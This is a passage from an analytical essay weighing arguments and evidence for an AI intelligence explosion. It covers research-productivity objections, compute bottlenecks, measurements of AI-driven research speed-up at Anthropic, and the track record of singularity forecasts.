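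An AI that replaced human researchers could hold a whole scientific literature in memory, which would remove one cause of falling productivity, but Thorstad points out that the easy discoveries would already have been made. Even a slow decline in the rate of improvement adds up over many generations. If each AI system improves on the last by 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is 5% smaller than the one before (9.5%, then about 9%, and so on), intelligence levels off at about seven times its starting value.

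But falling productivity doesn't always slow progress, because research effort can rise at the same time. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors. People could not use those transistors to double the number of chip engineers. If AI did the engineering, and twice as much computing power meant twice as many AI engineers, progress in chips would speed up despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

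The evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore not enough to refute the strong version. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI can add researchers, which r measures. For chips, r has historically been well above 1. For software, estimates of r are so close to 1 that a modest further decline could stop progress from accelerating.

### Thorstad's other objections

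Falling research productivity is one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Another is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs much stronger evidence than a few suggestive considerations.

This demand is fair to make of people who predict hyperbolic growth, but it is less convincing against steady exponential growth, which is common in computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many AI tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, their efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than four years, so a thousandfold rise in an input to AI is not extraordinary. A thousandfold rise in intelligence would be extraordinary, and supporters of the strong version need to explain why it would happen.

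Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. A process can't run faster than its slowest essential part allows. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be cut to almost nothing but the last tenth can't be reduced, the algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. Some steps in producing and running hardware are especially hard to speed up, such as mining the materials, building the factories and supplying the electricity.

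He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example only limits how fast progress can go, not how far. If a bottleneck held AI research to ten times its present pace, ten years would still bring a century of progress at today's pace. The strong version would still be true if that much progress were enough to leave people far behind.

His most original argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources put into it. Neil Thompson and colleagues, whose work he cites, studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence rises by the same amount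 each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow far faster than exponentially.

Progress in games can look steady or exponential depending on the scale, and neither description is more correct. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows steadily, but its odds against the original version multiply by about ten each time.

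Thorstad challenged supporters to name a plausible measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. The length of software tasks that AI can complete is now such a measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that in March 2024 Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. That rose to an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. An AI that can do a task 180 times as long isn't necessarily 180 times as intelligent, so the choice of scale is still a problem.

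The growth equation depends on better AI speeding up research, not on intelligence being proportional to computing power. Researchers can measure that speedup without agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

### Chalmers and Bostrom under criticism

Thorstad then asks whether the two best-known philosophical defences of the explosion overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing and his computer. The first problem is that this example covers only one, unusually favourable moment. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Critics can accept that small differences in talent produced large differences in results in the 1940s and still expect the effect to fade over many generations of AI.

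Second, the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design skill alone, as he does in his version with two separate abilities, but then the example would no longer fit, because Turing's computer could not design anything. Both criticisms seem right, so this example does not support the thesis, though recent AI may yet provide better evidence.

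Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect that AI would be easy to improve once it reached the human level. Thorstad sorts them into three groups: plausible scenarios that prove less than Bostrom thinks, restatements of the hope for an intelligence explosion, and mistakes about past trends. In one of the plausible scenarios, engineers who had simulated a human brain could quickly make the simulation run faster by simplifying its neurons. In another, an AI trained on a small database could learn much more from the whole Library of Congress.

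These improvements might be rapid, but the scenarios don't show that they would continue for long. Something much like the library example has already happened. Training language models on a large part of what people have published produced an enormous gain, but no company can repeat it because there is no second body of text comparable to the internet.

Thorstad's arguments show that Chalmers and Bostrom had not made a strong case for sustained growth, but they don't establish his claim that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". Each of his general reasons for expecting a slowdown depends on a quantity he doesn't estimate, such as how quickly returns fall or how much work a bottleneck affects.

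### More researchers or more computers

Computing power is the bottleneck that economists have studied most closely. An AI researcher has to test a promising idea, usually by training a model. If every chip is already in use, a million extra researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the price of computing falls by 1% relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants the cheapest mix of the two will use about σ% more computing per researcher. A common formula for research output is

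output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the labour while computing power stays the same.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
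| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

The figures for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are the formula's limits at those values. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips eventually stops further gains. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones early.

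*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of researchers and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their two analyses gave opposite results.

The baseline version measures research computing as a simple total. Companies used much more computing per researcher as it got relatively cheaper, so computing and researchers appear to be strong substitutes in this version. If they are, AI researchers could speed up progress considerably without more chips.

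Experiments now need more computing, so the second version measures computing by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the latest models. That number barely changed with the price, which gives a σ of about 0. In this case, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing unless the supply of computing also grew.

Four companies are a small sample, and Whitfill and Wu say that data on research computing and wages are especially limited. But better data might not settle the disagreement, because the two versions differ on what counts as a useful experiment. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the second is closer if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones.

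One recent case favours the second version. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

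Some evidence points the other way. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, less than outsiders had usually estimated. More efficient training also means that experiments need less computing power. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a test that takes a thousand chips today will take about 28 in two years.

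The company might still need more chips. Researchers found those better algorithms by running experiments while the supply of computing was growing quickly, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company also needs computing to run its AI researchers and train its final models. With a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

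### Physical limits

Physics rules out infinite intelligence at any date. A machine can use only the matter and energy it has had time to reach, and a finite amount of these can store and process only a finite amount of information. The very strong version, taken literally, is therefore false.

Thorstad's fifth and last reason concerns much closer limits. Packing more transistors into a chip means running more electricity through it, which will make it overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, so quantum effects interfere with them. These are serious obstacles to making transistors smaller, but AI companies have also gained computing power by buying more chips and designing them specially for AI. Gains in software don't depend on transistor size.

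The limits on a brain are also much tighter than those on a computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

Today's chips use far more energy than physics requires. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. Even if every operation had to erase 10,000 bits, the H100 would still use more than 20,000 times the minimum energy, though engineers may never get close to that minimum.

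This calculation covers only computing, but intelligence could run into limits of its own. For instance, no machine, however intelligent, could predict the weather on a particular day next year, and a machine that had almost perfected a skill could not improve it much further. These limits vary by task, however, and no known law of physics puts them all near the human level.

### How much AI research AI does

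Measurements of the feedback loop itself became available only recently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26%. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) dates the announcement to September and reports that the company will update its figures regularly.

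*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, which included messages and documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself).

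At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Anthropic describes this as Claude "leading" the work. In February, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. By August, more than 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI, though none reached AL5.

This rapid rise is probably real, even if the exact numbers are uncertain. But Claude did the rating, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose the method. AI can also raise its share by doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years.

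AI has also taken over some parts of research much faster than others. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A judge, also a copy of Claude, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This comparison favours the AI because Anthropic had picked bad human decisions. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

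### From a share of the work to a speed-up

A company in which AI leads 26% of the work may be developing AI more or less than 26% faster. Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index match the shares of time that the work used to take. If AI now did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for another 64% of the work, the job would take 42% as long as it did originally, making it 2.4 times as fast.

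When AI automates most of a task, the remaining human work takes up most of the time. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which an algorithm's slowest parts limit its overall speed. Anthropic has already noticed this bottleneck. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, and staff have many more ideas than they can pursue.

Such a bottleneck may not last if AI learns to do the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two ways in which AI can improve. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work on the tasks it can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When all the tasks are necessary, greater efficiency soon stops helping. For example, a hundred times as much code is of little use if one person has to review it all. Greater capability removes this bottleneck once AI can do the reviewing as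 well.

A large gain in one task can produce a smaller gain in overall progress, as with coding. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. A July note from METR (2026) estimates the effect on productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and a standard economic formula describes their work, then eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.83, times as productive. This assumes the new code is as useful as the old. The real gain could be smaller, because AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose and people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. AI help with tasks other than coding could make the gain larger.

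Researchers also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If eight times as much code makes labour 2.83 times as productive and computing doesn't change, software progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast.

Estimates of how much more productive labour must become to double the pace of AI development vary widely. The formula above gives about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times. The higher figure makes sense if labour is a poor substitute for computing, and the lower ones if it is a reasonably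 good substitute, which is largely the point on which the two versions of the Whitfill and Wu study differ.

### Direct measurements of speed

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them roughly 20% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later models do speed developers up. Trials like this have become less reliable, though, because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

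Researchers have therefore relied more on surveys. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The value estimates are probably closer to what matters for AI progress, since people can use their extra speed on tasks of little value.

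The best direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They tried to measure the pace of progress rather than how productive people felt.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

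The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check much of the analysis, since METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

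Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under 2, though the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

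Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, long before AI led any significant share of the research. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without any feedback from AI.

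*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, though METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training doesn't explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli replies that the computing used for experiments may explain much of it. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing so that they can test more ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. If so, the measured speed-up is weaker evidence of what AI could achieve with a fixed supply of chips, which is the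 case that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a single doubling would not show that the process sustains itself. A company might double its pace once by giving every researcher a team of coding agents, then stay at the new pace. The strong version would have much better support if the pace kept rising as models improved, and by more than growth in staff and computing could explain. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so repeating its study in late 2027 would test whether the pace keeps rising.

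## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion and their record

Most dated forecasts are about human-level AI or the surpassing claim, with far fewer about the strong version. Predicting human-level AI does not commit a forecaster to an intelligence explosion, because someone can expect AI to match people within three years and still doubt that it will then improve itself fast enough to leave them far behind.

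### Early forecasts

In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had seen that coal output kept doubling and concluded that technology, and eventually thought itself, would speed up in the same way, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). His forecast, which extended accelerating change to infinity, failed.

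Good's forecasts came closer to the strong version, but both of his dates have passed. He gave 1978 for machines that design better machines and 2000 for an ultraintelligent machine. But he called the second only more likely than not, and even well-calibrated forecasts of that kind can be wrong almost half the time.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. A university cluster that cost about $5 million reached that speed in 2003, and a $500 games console did in 2020. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but neither machine had anything like human intelligence.

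Vinge's main forecast, of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, is still open. He named the years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. But he also allowed for a computer network and its users together becoming superhumanly intelligent, so anyone who considers the internet a superhuman mind could say the forecast has already come true. His abstract also predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. This can't be scored, because nobody knows whether the computers of 2023, when the thirty years ended, would have been powerful enough with the right program.

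Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) are also unresolved. He made the first testable by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass a strict Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The second is harder to score because accounts of the singularity describe different events, either of which could happen without the other. Kahn describes 2045 as the year when AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, while Fisher and Severini describe it as the year when human and artificial intelligence fuse.

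### What AI researchers expect

Surveys cover more people than lists of famous forecasters, but many are mainly about human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people invited replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented.

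The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the newest published ones.

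| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The 2023 figures were 29% and 47%, and with only about 300 answers, a change of three points means little. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, but they did not become more convinced that an explosion would follow. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method described the results as "coming soon".

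The 2023 result can easily sound like either support for the argument or rejection of it, because about 53% of respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance and about 71% gave it a roughly even chance or less.

The question also doesn't quite describe the strong version, because it concerns the speed of technological progress, which a large enough workforce of human-level AIs might also raise tenfold. AI Impacts asked other respondents two related questions, telling them to assume that AI could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. But AI Impacts counted vastly cheaper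 AI as vastly better, so an AI barely more skilled than a person could qualify.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that they would do so in every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for particular years implied 34 years.

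The 2047 forecast is therefore a guess rather than a measurement. AI Impacts replies that every AI policy already relies on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than policymakers' unstated ones. This seems a good reason to run the surveys, but not to trust the exact dates.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one of the problems the year after the survey.

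The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If the event happened, an 81% forecast scores 0.04 and a 30% forecast scores 0.49. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, intended to be concrete enough to check. It describes the strong version of the singularity, with AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

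The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but their medians were later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year but still has an 80% chance of being wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

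Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. At that pace, the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two raised their estimate to about 75% after seeing data up to July. Few forecasters check their own predictions this openly, but the check was not independent. It also measured only progress leading up to an explosion, so it can't show whether progress will speed up sharply once AI does the research.

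The team's dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but an estimate that moves by more than a year in about three months can't be very precise.

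In the latest revision, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The title dates the intelligence explosion itself to 2027, but this milestone would only mark its likely start.

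They changed their forecast because of METR's October assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from it that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. If, as Tadepalli's criticism suggests, AI caused only half of the acceleration instead of METR's 80%, the same calculation would give about 1.4.

### Other forecasts from late 2026

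Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years.

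In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he has changed his mind about superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes Patel as now expecting superintelligence by 2030. But Patel's stated milestone is AI that matches the best experts in every field, which falls short of superintelligence.

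In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Human level, below the surpassing claim |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 | Human level, below the surpassing claim |
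| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Possible start of the strong version |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Surpassing claim, in breadth |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Possible start of the strong version |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Strong version, if that AI is far better |
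| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Human level |

Erdil's two estimates are compatible because he thinks an early explosion is possible but expects a slower path. The squared error of his 20% forecast will be 0.04 if no explosion happens before 2029 and 0.64 if one does, but neither outcome could show that 20% was the right probability.

### Vague terms and missing precedents

Vague terms let a forecaster claim success whatever happens. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a January 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". At the end of 2027, people will still be able to dispute what "broadly" and "almost" mean. Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.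 He was wrong if intelligence means ability at every kind of thinking, but someone who counted only breadth of knowledge could say he was right. The declarations of 2026 show how readily people announce that an undefined event has happened.

Careful surveys can also be unclear about which event they forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the expected share of the panel and the chance of rapid progress are different quantities. If every member were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", for example, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

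A better approach is to tie forecasts to stated conditions. In a pilot survey by METR and the same institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical situations. Eighteen people are too few to support firm conclusions, but with a conditional forecast, readers at least know what evidence would make it relevant.

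Extrapolation is a problem even when the terms are clear. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their use of METR's task lengths. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, which can change the predicted date enormously.

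Skeptics can extrapolate just as badly. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected the share of users to level off at around 72%, though he presented the number as a rough idea and not a scientific result. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92% and still rising.

Forecasters who distrust trend curves often ask how frequently similar events have happened. An intelligence explosion has no agreed reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to supply a starting probability. If the farming and industrial revolutions are the right comparison, two in about 10,000 years suggest a chance of roughly 2% per century. Hanson used the same two events but counted economic doublings instead of years, which puts another shift in this century. Someone who compared the explosion with past predictions of human-level AI would expect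 it to come later than predicted. This uncertainty is an equally good reason to distrust a confident date and a confident claim that an explosion will never happen.

### Faith and money

Critics have also questioned why people believe in a singularity. Fisher and Severini cite several critics, including the philosopher John Gray, who accuse Kurzweil of arguing as a believer and not as a scientist. Kurzweil replied "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, and he has called the singularity our "destiny".

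Others suspect commercial motives, since a company that sells AI can raise money more easily if investors think its products will soon be superhuman. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors.

Both charges are about motives, which don't settle whether a claim is true. Someone can believe a correct theorem for a bad reason, and skeptics may have motives too, such as the wish to seem sensible. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to mood. He says he worries because he is "mildly depressed", but his mood doesn't affect whether AI can improve itself.

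Motives matter when a forecast depends on someone's word. If an executive gives a date without an argument, a financial interest is a reason to trust it less. A published calculation requires less trust because anyone can check it. Commercial interest also can't fully explain alarm about AI. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

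### Disagreements that are not about evidence

Fisher and Severini argue that people who study the same technology disagree about its future largely because of assumptions that are not technical. They divide them into four groups:

- Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think it inevitable that AI will transform society.
- Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think this is likely but not certain.
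- Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also make long-term forecasts but expect progress to slow.
- Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts. Among them are the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his own estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide these groups, and science can't prove an answer to any of them. The first is whether something that isn't biological can be intelligent, and whether we could recognise it if it were. The philosopher John Searle argued that nothing non-biological can be intelligent. For forecasting, this is mostly a disagreement about the meaning of "intelligent". A machine that outperformed every scientist at designing machines could cause an intelligence explosion even if Searle were right that it wasn't intelligent.

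The second question is how much history to use. Kurzweil and Modis begin their curves near the start of the universe, while most economists use decades of data. No experiment could show which is right, because the choice depends on whether a single process has operated for all that time. Evidence about computer chips won't persuade someone who denies that chips and the evolution of brains belong on the same curve.

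The third question is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks. Estimates of the returns to research and measurements of how fast AI companies are progressing both bear on this, so Fisher and Severini seem wrong to treat it as a question that evidence can't help answer. The results are uncertain, but better data could narrow the disagreement.

Their typology is most useful for identifying overconfidence. Strong transformationalists have to be certain of their answers to all three questions, whereas weak ones need only think their answers likely. If someone gave each of three independent assumptions a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%.

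Fisher and Severini also point out that belief can affect the outcome. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, which makes it more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if it alarms governments enough to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues therefore assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition is reasonable, but if 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, people could argue about whether a slowdown was "substantial".

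### Two forecasts that someone could score

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a judge and a rule for doubtful cases. A forecaster could assign a probability to each statement below and receive a Brier score at the deadline.

The strong version:

> By 31 December 2035, an AI system will beat human teams on at least 18 of 20 research and design problems, each from a different field. Each human team will have ten leading specialists, three months, and no software newer than 2020. The AI system will have one week per problem. No more than five years before the win, its developer will have had the first AI able to replace its whole research staff, and AI will have made at least 95% of the developer's research decisions since then. An independent panel will set the problems, judge the answers without knowing who produced them, and inspect the developer's records. If no such contest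 takes place, the forecast is false.

The contest tests whether AI is far ahead of people, the 95% rule tests whether AI drove the improvement, and the five-year limit defines "soon". The teams would need about 50 person-years of specialists' work, which is expensive but affordable for a large AI company or a government.

A weaker form, the economic singularity:

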